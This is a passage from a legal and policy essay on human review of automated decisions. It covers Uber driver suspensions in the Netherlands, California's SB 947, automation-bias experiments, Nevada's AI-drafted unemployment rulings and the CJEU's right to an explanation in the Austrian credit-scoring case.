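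Uber has appealed, so the authority's findings are not final. Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report on the decision, includes Uber's defence that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that drivers could dispute them, and that the company never automated permanent deactivations. The last claim contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings, and evidence from individual files should be able to settle the disagreement.

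The argument about brief suspensions is harder to assess. A two-hour block on a quiet morning may not affect a driver significantly, but a three-day block costs someone who drives six days a week half her weekly income. In some situations a company should not wait for a reviewer, such as when a passenger reports that the driver is drunk. But the software checked for things like unnecessary detours and trips that drivers accepted without meaning to complete. Uber can refund an inflated fare, so it would usually lose little by letting the driver work for another hour while an employee checks the route.

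Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and it excludes temporary blocks for suspected fraud. The authority has not published its own total of affected drivers. It set the fine in relation to Uber's worldwide turnover. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85 per cent of 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent.

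### A reviewer with 60 cases an hour

The rulings do not contain a complete test of meaningful human involvement, but they and the official guidelines supply most of one. European data protection authorities require more than a symbolic gesture, and they want the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš explains. A workable test would ask about five things:

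- Information: can the reviewer see the evidence behind the flag, as well as facts that the software did not use?
- Competence: does she know how the software goes wrong, and what honest driving looks like in the data?
- Authority: can she reject the flag without asking a superior? Draft guidance that the Dutch authority published in 2025 adds that reviewers must actually overrule the software when the case calls for it.
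- Time: can she consider the evidence before the decision takes effect?
- Record: did she write down at the time what she looked at and why she agreed or disagreed?

The other conditions imply that a reviewer needs enough time, since evidence she has no time to read cannot influence her. The appeal ruling implies that companies need to keep a record of the review, because Uber lost for lack of evidence. *Unequal Uncertainty* also recommends that companies log whether the reviewer agreed with the software's prediction and why.

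Suppose an experienced reviewer clears 60 fraud flags an hour. She has access to all the trip data and may reject any flag. One driver is flagged for 12 cancelled rides. At one minute per flag, she has five seconds for each ride and no time to check the driver's history or ask for an explanation. A ten-minute phone call would take up the time for ten cases. If she deactivates the driver within the minute, she has probably just accepted the software's conclusion, and her competence and authority have made no difference.

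However, an average of one minute per case does not show how long she spends on the drivers she removes. She might reject 55 flags in 30 seconds each because the map shows an obvious reason for the detour. These quick decisions do not harm those 55 drivers, and they leave her six and a half minutes for each of the other five, which could be enough for a simple case. But if she approves 55 deactivations in 30 seconds each and spends the rest of the hour on five doubtful flags, 55 people lose their work with hardly any human involvement. A regulator would therefore need to know the time spent on deactivations as well as the number of cases per hour.

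A design that looks sensible could easily produce the second pattern. Some systems send cases to a person only when the software's prediction is uncertain, and *Unequal Uncertainty* warns that people may then rubber-stamp the confident predictions. This saves time, but a driver would get the least attention when the prediction is confident and wrong. The right belongs to each affected person, so careful review of someone else's case does not satisfy it.

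Uber's rule that two employees must agree would help only if the second one formed her own view. She may add very little if she has only a minute and can see that a colleague has already confirmed the fraud. The written record would help show whether she assessed the case herself. Someone who never opened a file could enter "Fraud confirmed" 55 times, but it would be harder to describe which rides looked suspicious and what the driver said about them without reading anything. A reviewer who always agrees with the software may still be checking each case, because good software would make few mistakes.

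Article 22 concerns who makes a decision, not how well they make it. This answers the possible objection that the test demands more of reviewers than the law demands of managers. A manager who removes a driver he dislikes after ten seconds' thought has not breached the article, however unfair the decision, because his dislike determined the result. The hurried reviewer fails the test because his involvement had no effect on the result. Drivers have to rely on employment and contract law for protection against hasty or spiteful managers.

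### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since adopted more specific rules for companies like Uber. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Unlike Article 22, it contains no exception for consent or contractual necessity. Because the rule covers suspensions, a company could not defend an automatic block by saying that a person would review it later.

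Workers are also entitled to written reasons for such a decision by the day it takes effect, and to have the company review it and reply within two weeks. The right to an explanation also covers decisions that software only supported, so, at least for platform work, companies lose the advantage that the Dutch reading of Article 15 gives them for including a reviewer.

The directive sets no minimum time for a human decision, so a company could employ someone to approve 60 deactivations an hour and claim to comply. But it requires the people overseeing automated systems to have the necessary competence, training and authority, including the authority to override the software, and it protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. That protection matters for a reviewer with an hourly target, who may be formally allowed to reject a flag but expect trouble if she falls behind.

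Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Linklaters' *The EU Platform Work Directive* gives the same month as the deadline for another of the directive's main rules, under which platform workers are presumed to be employees unless the company proves otherwise. A directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company, so a driver can rely on these rules against Uber only where her country has adopted them. The British drivers who won in Amsterdam cannot rely on the directive for work in Britain, which left the EU before the directive was passed.

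## California's rule that a person must check the machine: whether review works

Dutch courts judged Uber's reviewers under a law that does not mention reviewers, but a new California statute requires human review of some employment decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. It prohibits employers from disciplining or dismissing an employee based on software alone. If an employer relies mainly on software, a person must corroborate the decision. According to a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, the act is the first such law in the United States (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026).

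A rule like this protects employees only if the people who check software catch its mistakes. In most experiments, people have not caught them reliably.

### What the reviewer has to do

The Act covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human discretion, if the result materially affects people. The final text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers outright from using such software to break labour or civil rights law, to infer protected characteristics such as religion or disability, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against those workers.

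An employer may not rely solely on the software to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the software's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision. This gives the reviewer real power, although the employer can still dismiss the employee on other grounds.

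The Act is much less demanding about how the reviewer reaches her conclusion. She may look at personnel files, managers' evaluations or the employee's work, or interview witnesses, but she may instead use the data that went into the output. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, mentions a company whose camera system wrongly penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. Suppose such a system reports nine cases of dangerous driving and the company wants to dismiss the driver. A reviewer who opens the log will find nine entries that match the report, while one who watches the footage will see the other cars cutting in. The system collected both the log and the footage, so either check seems to satisfy the Act. A court might hold that a log cannot corroborate itself, but the Act's wording makes that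 ruling harder to justify.

The Act also sets no minimum time for the check. It does not require the reviewer to be trained or to be independent of the manager who wants the dismissal. The Act does not define "primarily" either, so an employer can argue that the software was one factor among many, as TeamBank argued about its credit scores.

But once the authorities show that an employer used software to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. Such a provision could have helped the drivers in Amsterdam and the loan applicants in Munich. This burden of proof also gives employers a good reason to record what their reviewers did, which the Act does not expressly require.

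The employee receives a written notice that the employer relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the output. She can ask for a description of the data about her, but she cannot sue under the Act. An earlier version would have let workers claim damages in court, but the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed this. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the Act, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. At one violation each, a hundred unchecked dismissals would cost an employer $50,000, probably less than a year's salary and benefits for one good reviewer, though the authorities can also seek punitive damages.

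Unlike the GDPR, the Act has no exception for an individual's consent. A union can waive the Act, but only in a collective agreement that contains its own protection from algorithmic management.

### How the Act differs from the bill vetoed in 2025

Newsom had vetoed McNerney's previous bill, *SB 7*, in October 2025. It would have required employers to give workers 30 days' notice before introducing decision software, keep a list of all such systems, and tell job applicants if software would be used in hiring. It would also have barred employers from using customer ratings as the software's only or main input. Newsom objected that the notices would burden businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" and that ratings can help reward good employees. The new Act contains none of these four rules.

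The final Act also covers fewer people than the earlier versions. SB 7 protected independent contractors and applied to "deactivation", which is how Uber's drivers lost their work. SB 947 still did both in June 2026, when Uber and Lyft were among its registered opponents. The final version protects employees, and its ban mentions only discipline and termination. The word "deactivation" still appears in the clause on the burden of proof, apparently by oversight. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover drivers who work through an app as independent contractors.

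The reviewer's task also changed. SB 7 would have required her to gather and review any other relevant information, but it attached no consequence to her findings. SB 947 bars the employer from using an output that fails the check. Its June version also required an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but that requirement was gone by September. The Act that Newsom signed is stricter than SB 7 about what happens after a failed check, but looser about what the check must involve.

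### Whether a human check changes the result

Supporters of the bill cited a 2025 survey by the company ResumeBuilder, in which 60 per cent of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals. A fifth of those managers let it make final decisions without human input. If these figures are roughly right, the Act will force that fifth to change how they dismiss people. The other managers already take part in the decisions, so how well their employees are protected depends on how much human participation improves those decisions.

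In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and compared them with the research on how people use these tools. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed software, because officials can point to the human who is supposed to catch its errors. Green wanted agencies to show, before they introduce an algorithm, that its use is justified and that the proposed oversight works.

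*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) later combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Adding AI tended to help when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding people tended to worsen the AI's results when it was the better one. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a lot since. If the pattern has held, human checks are now harder to justify for accuracy in tasks where AI has overtaken people.

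These averages conceal how a check goes wrong, and two more recent experiments on hiring point in nearly opposite directions.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an experiment in which University of Washington researchers asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates for interview, in four rounds. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, and names and affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled their race. Participants had no AI recommendation in one round and saw neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice in the others. The researchers wrote the advice themselves to control the degree of bias. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people chose candidates of different races at equal rates without AI. With biased advice, they picked the favoured group up to 90 per cent of the time.

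*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

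Some of the professionals decided alone. Others received recommendations from either a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" model, which ignored both. The researchers told people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without a model's advice, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women, but their bias by nationality remained. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. Despite the warning, they were no more willing to reject the generic model's advice than the fair model's.

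Yet the professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite having reason not to. The professionals overrode the software partly to suit their own preferences, but the biased advice still shifted their choices overall.

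The experiments probably had different results partly because they were designed differently. When four candidates are equally good, a recommendation may be the only thing that separates them, and following it seems to do no harm. The professionals in Italy and Germany compared applicants who differed in income, education and interview score, so they had their own reasons to disagree with the recommendation. A reviewer under SB 947 could be in either position, depending on how much she knows about the employee.

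The European result also suggests that a reviewer who catches only some of the software's mistakes can introduce bias. Suppose software flags 100 men and 100 women for dismissal, and 20 flags in each group are mistaken. A reviewer clears 15 of the men's mistaken flags but only 5 of the women's. Her review cuts wrongful dismissals from 40 to 20, but 15 of those 20 fall on women, whereas the software alone treated the sexes equally.

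Neither experiment tested a thorough investigation. The participants judged strangers from a few facts on a screen and could not telephone anyone. Surati, Bellini and Black note in *Resume-ing Control* (2026) that the Washington participants did not include human resources professionals. The results are better evidence about a quick desk check, which the Act allows, than about a review that includes interviewing witnesses.

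Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025 about how they use generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but they also described using AI to write job requirements, draw up interview criteria and summarise what candidates had said. A recruiter who rejects someone after reading such a summary makes the decision herself, but bases it on material that software selected. The study relied on a small group of volunteers describing their work from memory, so it can't establish how often this changes who gets the job. It does suggest that a check at the end of the process may come too late, since the reviewer would need to go back to the interview to notice what the summary left out.

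SB 947 does not cover hiring, so it does not apply to these cases. European data protection authorities plan an action on recruitment in 2027, and it could be useful for them to ask what recruiters see before making a decision, as well as who signs the rejection.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is partly reasonable. If software has been right in the last 50 cases, expecting it to be right in the next one makes sense, and checking each case fully would waste most of the reviewer's time. But a mistaken case usually looks like the others until someone examines it. Under the EU's AI Act, people overseeing high-risk systems should be aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, given that the professionals in the European experiment had an explicit warning about discrimination.

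Workload also encourages reviewers to agree with the machine. Someone with a queue of flagged employees saves time by agreeing, as does someone who approves requests from AI agents all day. Disagreeing often creates extra work, because reviewers have to explain themselves only when they disagree.

Blame also gives the reviewer a reason to agree with the software. If she clears a driver against its advice and he later causes an accident, she will have to answer for it, whereas if she confirms a mistaken dismissal, she can point to the software. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people did not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, perhaps because they saw it as an authority that bore the responsibility. But the employer can say that a human made the decision, so the reviewer may take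 the public blame for a mistake that she had neither the time nor the information to prevent.

In follow-up interviews, participants in the European study said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

### Nevada's five-minute rulings

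Time pressure could affect more qualified reviewers, such as the state referees who decide unemployment benefit appeals in Nevada. A referee holds a hearing and then writes a ruling. In a new system run by Google, AI reads the hearing transcript and documents, applies Nevada law and drafts the ruling, which the referee must approve before it goes out.

The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that the state would introduce the system within weeks. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in the same publication, describes the system as already in use and says claimants cannot opt out.

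Officials say the AI takes about five minutes to write a draft, and a person takes another 10 to 30 minutes to review it. Referees working without AI take between 10 minutes and several hours, so the new process may be slower for the simplest appeals. Any large time savings have to come from hard cases, where a referee who once spent three hours might now spend 30 minutes. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, said in Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* that the state would save much time only if the reviews were cursory.

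That is a little too pessimistic. Some of the three hours went on typing, citing statutes and summarising testimony, which a referee can hand over without handing over the decision. Unlike Uber's reviewers in Kraków, she also conducted the hearing, so she may well know how she would rule before she sees the draft.

How much time a referee needs to check a draft depends on the kind of mistake the AI makes. In tests on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong law and sometimes failed to use all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said both problems had been fixed. A referee who knows the law can spot a wrong citation by reading the draft. But she has to go back to the file to notice a missing document, and ten minutes may not be enough for that.

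The contract required the AI's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers, in 90 per cent of cases. At that rate, referees would still have to find ten wrong drafts in every hundred. When the state first described the plan in 2024, a referee who disagreed with a draft was to revise it, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. Such investigations could improve the software, but they also make agreeing with a draft easier than disagreeing for a busy referee. A Nevada court cannot substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's, so if a referee signs a ruling that contains a fact the AI invented, the court may have to accept that fact, and the claimant may have little chance to correct the error.

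The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, lists decision times cut by up to 75 per cent and "significantly improved" consistency. But the state was still testing the AI on old appeals the following March, so these results cannot come from live appeals. The entry also did not report how often referees had corrected a draft, which would be better evidence about the human check than speed is.

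The case for speed was strongest in 2023, when more than 40,000 appeals were waiting and some people could not pay for food or rent. By 2024 fewer than 5,000 were waiting. With a backlog that small, the state can give its referees more time.

### Apparent and actual involvement

A ruling signed by a referee looks like a human decision whether she spent three hours on it or three minutes. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a human has authority over a decision from whether one appears to. Software may make the decision in a process that seems to involve human judgment, or people may do the work out of sight in a service that is presented as automated.

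European law tries to address the false appearance of human judgment through a test of whether a person's involvement was meaningful. But the affected person can usually judge only by appearances. If she thinks an experienced referee weighed her evidence, she may accept a ruling she would have challenged had she known how it was made. Voters and legislators can be misled in the same way, and may decide not to regulate software because they believe someone is checking it.

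The notice under SB 947 could make this worse. It must tell the dismissed employee that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. At the delivery company, the driver would get the same notice whether the reviewer had watched the footage or only counted the entries in the log. A more useful notice would state what the reviewer examined, such as "The reviewer compared the nine alerts with the log," so that the driver would know what to complain about.

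### What has made review better

Researchers have had some success in getting people to think before they agree with the machine. In the Washington experiment, bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test for unconscious associations. The test takes only a few minutes, but it left most of the bias in place.

Changing the order of the work may help more. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people wait for the AI's advice, ask for it, or make their own decision before seeing it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing people an explanation did. Participants also liked them least, which may explain why employers rarely choose them. Nevada could adopt one with little extra work by having each referee write down a provisional ruling after the hearing, before opening the draft.

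Better software helps too, as the fair model's effect on gender bias showed. But the professionals remained biased by nationality, so Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the final decisions as well as the software's recommendations. They also want organisations to review overrides and give feedback to the people who make them.

Careful reviewers will also agree with good software most of the time, so employers need a measure other than the agreement rate. They could add mistaken flags to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, much as airports test security staff with fake images of weapons. The review is worth having if reviewers catch 18 of 20. An employer whose reviewers catch only 2 needs more reviewers or different ones, and should not tell a dismissed employee that a human corroborated the decision. SB 947 does not require such a test, but an employer that has to prove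 it corroborated its decisions would be wise to run one.

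## A refused phone contract in Austria: the power to contest

A reviewer in California can corroborate a dismissal without speaking to the employee. In an appeal, the affected person brings the challenge and can add facts and arguments that nobody else has. Some defenders of human decisions base their case on this power to contest, because they doubt that anyone can argue with a machine. A dispute over a refused phone contract in Austria raised the question of how much a person must know before she can contest a decision.

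The customer, known in court papers as CK, wanted a mobile contract for 10 euros a month. The operator refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had given CK little more than a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

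The agency disclosed nothing further after losing. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the agency had already done enough, so CK sued again. Vienna's administrative court then noticed that the score the agency had shown CK indicated very good credit, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay 10 euros a month. The agency seemed to have explained a different calculation from the one it had used.

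### What the agency must explain

In February 2022 the Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which put it on hold until it had decided the SCHUFA case. On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them came about. The judges reasoned that people cannot properly contest an automated decision, as Article 22(3) of the GDPR entitles them to, without understanding the reasons for it. They also relied on recital 71, so an explanation mentioned only in the GDPR's non-binding preamble is now part of an enforceable right.

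The agency must explain, concisely and in plain language, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The complexity of the software does not excuse the agency from this duty.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving CK the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough on its own, because an ordinary person could not follow either. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

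Suppose an agency calculates a score *S* as follows:

*S* = 70 − 6*m* + 2*t* − 20*d*

Here *m* is the number of times a customer has moved in the past three years, *t* is the number of years she has been with her bank, and *d* is the number of unpaid debts. The phone operator requires a score of 60. According to the agency's records, one customer has moved four times, has been with her bank for three years and has no unpaid debts, so her score is 70 − 24 + 6 = 52.

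The agency could tell her that it had used socio-demographic data and weighted them equally, but that would give her nothing to dispute. It could print the formula without defining the variables or including her values for them, which would be accurate but just as useless to her. A real formula might have hundreds of terms, so even defining the variables might not help her much.

A better letter would read: "Your score was 52, and the operator requires 60. Our records show four changes of address in three years. With two or fewer, you would have passed." The customer has moved only once, so she can see that the agency has confused her with someone else. She sends proof of her address, and her score rises to 70. If she had moved four times, she would still know what to contest. She could reply that she is a trainee doctor whose hospital sends her to a new town every few months, and that she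 has paid every bill.

Even in this letter, the agency can choose which changes to mention. It might discuss her moves without revealing that her sex had also lowered her score. The Vienna expert listed date of birth, address and sex among the data at issue, so CK could reasonably have wanted to know how a man with her record would have scored.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes letting affected people run such tests themselves. CK could change one entry at a time and see whether the result changed, without learning how the software worked. Applicants could also use the tests to find a false answer that gets them accepted. This matters little where the agency takes addresses from a public register, but a lender that relies on applicants to state their income would have to check their answers.

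### Trade secrets and false explanations

An agency can no longer withhold an explanation simply by calling its method a trade secret. If it believes that an explanation would reveal such a secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the affected person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion.

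The same procedure could help with untrue explanations. The Vienna expert wanted CK to receive a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether its account was consistent. The CJEU did not give her a right to the list, but a court can inspect other people's data and show her all or part of it. If the Vienna court confirms that the score the agency gave CK differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency must also explain the difference.

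This is a sensible compromise, since CK doesn't need to know her neighbours' scores if a judge can compare them for her. But it makes her depend on an official to find out whether the explanation is true. More than five years passed between the first court ruling in her favour and the CJEU's judgment, and few people would pursue a case that long over a contract for 10 euros a month.

### The argument from contestability

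In the United States, most proposals for regulating AI rely on rules for whole systems, such as audits. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should also be able to challenge decisions about themselves. They model this right on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, but would apply it to private companies as well as the state. A defence of human decisions can build on their argument:

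1. A consequential decision is an exercise of power over the affected person, and the rule of law requires that she be able to challenge it.
2. The challenge must be real, so she must be able to learn the reasons, answer them and get the decision changed.
3. Automation endangers such challenges, because software can be hard to understand, people tend to trust it too much, and appeals reduce the savings that made automation attractive.
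4. Anyone who automates consequential decisions must therefore provide a real way to challenge them.
5. Only a human being can properly hear a challenge.

The first four steps are close to Kaminski and Urban's case for a right to contest. The fifth step makes the argument a case for a human decision.

The first step does not depend on the decision being mistaken. The trainee doctor's data are correct and the agency applied its formula properly, but she can still object that frequent moves should not count against someone who pays her bills. If nobody has to listen, the agency can control her access to a phone with a rule it never has to defend to her. An agency that expects such objections also has a reason to drop factors it can't justify, which benefits customers who never complain.

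Huq doubts that taking part in a decision has enough value in itself to support a right to a human decision. He notes that most American criminal defendants take part in their trials through a lawyer, so the law seems to protect the choice of a representative more than personal involvement. This is a weak objection to contestability, because people who choose someone to speak for them are still heard. He is more persuasive when he questions the claim that people obey the law more readily after officials have listened to them. Psychologists have found evidence for this claim, but later research has challenged it.

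A fair challenge has four main requirements:

- Notice: the affected person must know about the decision and how to object in time for an objection to help. Someone refused a phone contract can usually wait for an appeal, but someone who depends on welfare for food may not be able to. Bellovin, in *Contestability*, cites *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 case in which the US Supreme Court required a hearing before the state stopped welfare payments.
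- Reasons: she needs to know what counted against her, in enough detail to dispute it.
- A hearing: whoever hears the appeal must consider what she adds, including facts for which the original form had no box.
- Power to reverse: the appeal must be able to get her the contract. It should also correct the agency's record, or the next operator will refuse her too.

Stewart would add access to evidence and a clear standard for winning. Stewart coded 168 legal disputes about algorithms in 19 countries. In the disputes that had ended, people without access to evidence about the software won 1 of 11, while people with at least partial access won 101 of 109. Stewart warns that the kinds of case that reach court probably explain much of the difference. The coding may also have widened it. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims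 about the software, which people with strong cases can often do without access. The figures are weak evidence that giving everyone access would raise the success rate, although it is hard to see how anyone could rebut a score without examining it.

Formal rights also do little for people who cannot use them. American debtors sued by a bank are entitled to notice, a hearing and an appeal, but the bank nearly always has a lawyer and the debtor usually has none. A letter that customers can understand without a lawyer therefore helps them more than its legal status suggests.

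Kaminski and Urban distinguish four basic models for challenging a decision, based on two choices lawmakers make. Lawmakers can specify the details of a challenge in advance or leave them to whoever applies the law, and they can concentrate on procedure or give people substantive grounds for winning. The Platform Work Directive's two-week deadline for replying to a worker is a detailed procedural rule. Article 22(3) of the GDPR is much vaguer, since it gives people a right to contest a decision without setting a deadline or specifying what would make the challenge succeed.

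### Could a second machine hear the appeal?

Suppose an employee at one phone operator decides every application, gives no reasons and accepts no appeals. At another, software decides and sends a letter like the better one above, and someone who can reverse the refusal answers objections within a day. Only the second operator's customers can contest a refusal, even though software made it. The need to be able to contest a decision is therefore no reason to have a human make the initial one, as long as the appeal is good and comes early enough.

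The GDPR requires human intervention on request, so in Europe a second machine could not be the only recourse against an automated decision. Whether this requirement is justified depends on what the appeal is about.

If the agency has recorded the wrong number of moves, a program can compare the customer's documents with the public register and recalculate the score. It could do this within a minute at any hour, whereas a human appeal might take weeks. There is little reason to insist on a person here, except as a fallback when the program wrongly rejects a document.

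The trainee doctor's appeal is harder, because it rests on a fact the formula doesn't use. In 2020 Huq described automated decisions as seemingly unresponsive to the reasons people offer, and that is still true of a scoring formula with three inputs. But a language model can read her letter, request her hospital contract and consider whether her moves are evidence about her finances. An employee with 15 minutes per case may not do better. Huq also notes that a program can sometimes explain another program's output better than a person can.

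Another customer might argue that the agency should not count moves at all. Only someone who can change the formula can fully grant this appeal, and a junior employee has no more power to do so than a program. Dropping a factor affects every customer and the agency's income, so its managers will probably want to make that decision themselves. The customer then needs a way to reach those managers, or a regulator who can overrule them, but she does not need a human to hear every appeal.

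A second program might also repeat the first one's mistake. If both learned from the same records, both may treat people who move often as unreliable. Human colleagues can share a prejudice too, and a program built by another company from different data might be more independent than a coworker. Regulators could test the second program by submitting appeals that ought to succeed and counting how many it grants.

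So the fifth step holds only where people handle challenges better than machines do, and there are probably fewer such cases every year. Someone might still want a human to hear her appeal because a machine cannot take responsibility for the answer, but that reason rests on answerability, which is a separate ground for the right.

### Who appeals, and who should win

Huq also objects to individual appeals to a human reviewer because they may add more mistakes than they remove. He cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding a statistical tool. He adds that some people appeal because the machine got their case wrong, but others appeal a correct refusal because they have nothing to lose, and a reviewer cannot always tell them apart.

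Suppose an operator refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Forty of those 100 appeal, along with 200 of the 900 it refused correctly. The reviewer reverses 30 of the wrongful refusals but also 40 of the correct ones. There are now 70 wrongful refusals and 40 wrongful acceptances, or 110 mistakes instead of 100. A stricter reviewer who reversed the same 30 wrongful refusals but only 10 of the correct ones would reduce the total to 80, so the objection depends on how good the reviewer is.

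It also depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Wrongly accepting someone for a phone contract may cost the operator a few unpaid bills of 10 euros, while wrongly refusing someone may leave them without a phone number to give employers. So 110 mistakes could well be better than 100 if fewer of them are wrongful refusals. Bail is different, because a wrongful release can lead to a violent crime.

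Huq's concern about fairness is harder to answer. He illustrates it with school grades in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. In 2020 the organisers of the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification, cancelled exams for 175,000 students because of the pandemic and estimated their grades from coursework and past data. Students could not appeal the predictive part. England also calculated grades for A-levels, the exams that decide university entry. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the English model combined teachers' rankings of their pupils with each school's past results. An outstanding pupil could therefore get a lower grade because earlier pupils at her school had done badly.

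Tes (2020), an education magazine, reported that the share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, which charge fees, but by only 2 points at comprehensives. Huq asks how individual appeals would affect such results. Wealthier families would be more likely to challenge grades that were too low, and nobody would challenge grades that were too high. Appeals could then widen the gap even if every successful one corrected a real mistake.

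Records of ordinary exam appeals support the prediction about who appeals. Scott's *Independent schools challenge twice as many exam results than state schools* reports that independent schools requested reviews of one in eight A-level exams and state schools one in 13, and that the independent schools' requests succeeded no more often. If the success rates were about equal, independent schools obtained roughly 1.6 times as many corrections per exam. People marked these exams, so the figures don't measure how well reviewers correct a machine.

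Money is part of the reason. Scotland began charging for unsuccessful appeals in 2014, and the gap in appeal rates between private and state schools then doubled, according to figures reported by Tes. Private schools appealed 6.8 per cent of their exam entries and state schools 2.4 per cent. Scotland later let pupils appeal directly and for free. Independent School Management's *Scottish independent schools more likely to win exam grade appeals* reports that state schools then accounted for 36,590 appeals and private schools for 2,700. State schools have far more pupils, so these totals do not show whether the gap in appeal rates closed. Private schools still won more often, succeeding in 12.8 per cent of their appeals compared with 9.8 per cent for state schools.

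Exams in England also show how to limit reviewers' own mistakes. The regulator, Ofqual, found that examiners were more generous when they knew they were re-marking a paper. McInerney, in *Why access to exam appeals rather than how they are re remarked*, describes how Ofqual changed their task, so that they now raise a mark only if the original was clearly wrong, not just because they would have marked slightly higher. According to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level*, schools and pupils challenged 58,830 AS and A-level grades in summer 2025, and 24 per cent went up while less than 0.1 per cent went down. Without appeals, about 14,000 grades would presumably have stayed too low. But Huq is right that appeals do almost nothing about grades that are too high.

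Huq would rely mainly on audits of whole systems. His best example is MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud. Between 2013 and 2015 it labelled 40,195 claims fraudulent, and about 85 per cent of those labels were wrong. Some 34,000 people would have had to appeal successfully to correct every error, whereas one audit could have stopped the system. However, when people worked with MiDAS, their rate of false fraud findings was about 44 per cent. That rate is still terrible, but it does not support the view that adding people makes matters worse.

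One reply is that a society can have both audits and appeals, as Kaminski and Urban propose. An audit might show that a scoring system is accurate overall without revealing that it has confused one customer with another. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) adds that individual challenges can uncover errors that affect many people. CK's complaint about one phone contract, for example, established a right to an explanation throughout the EU and removed Austria's general exception for trade secrets.

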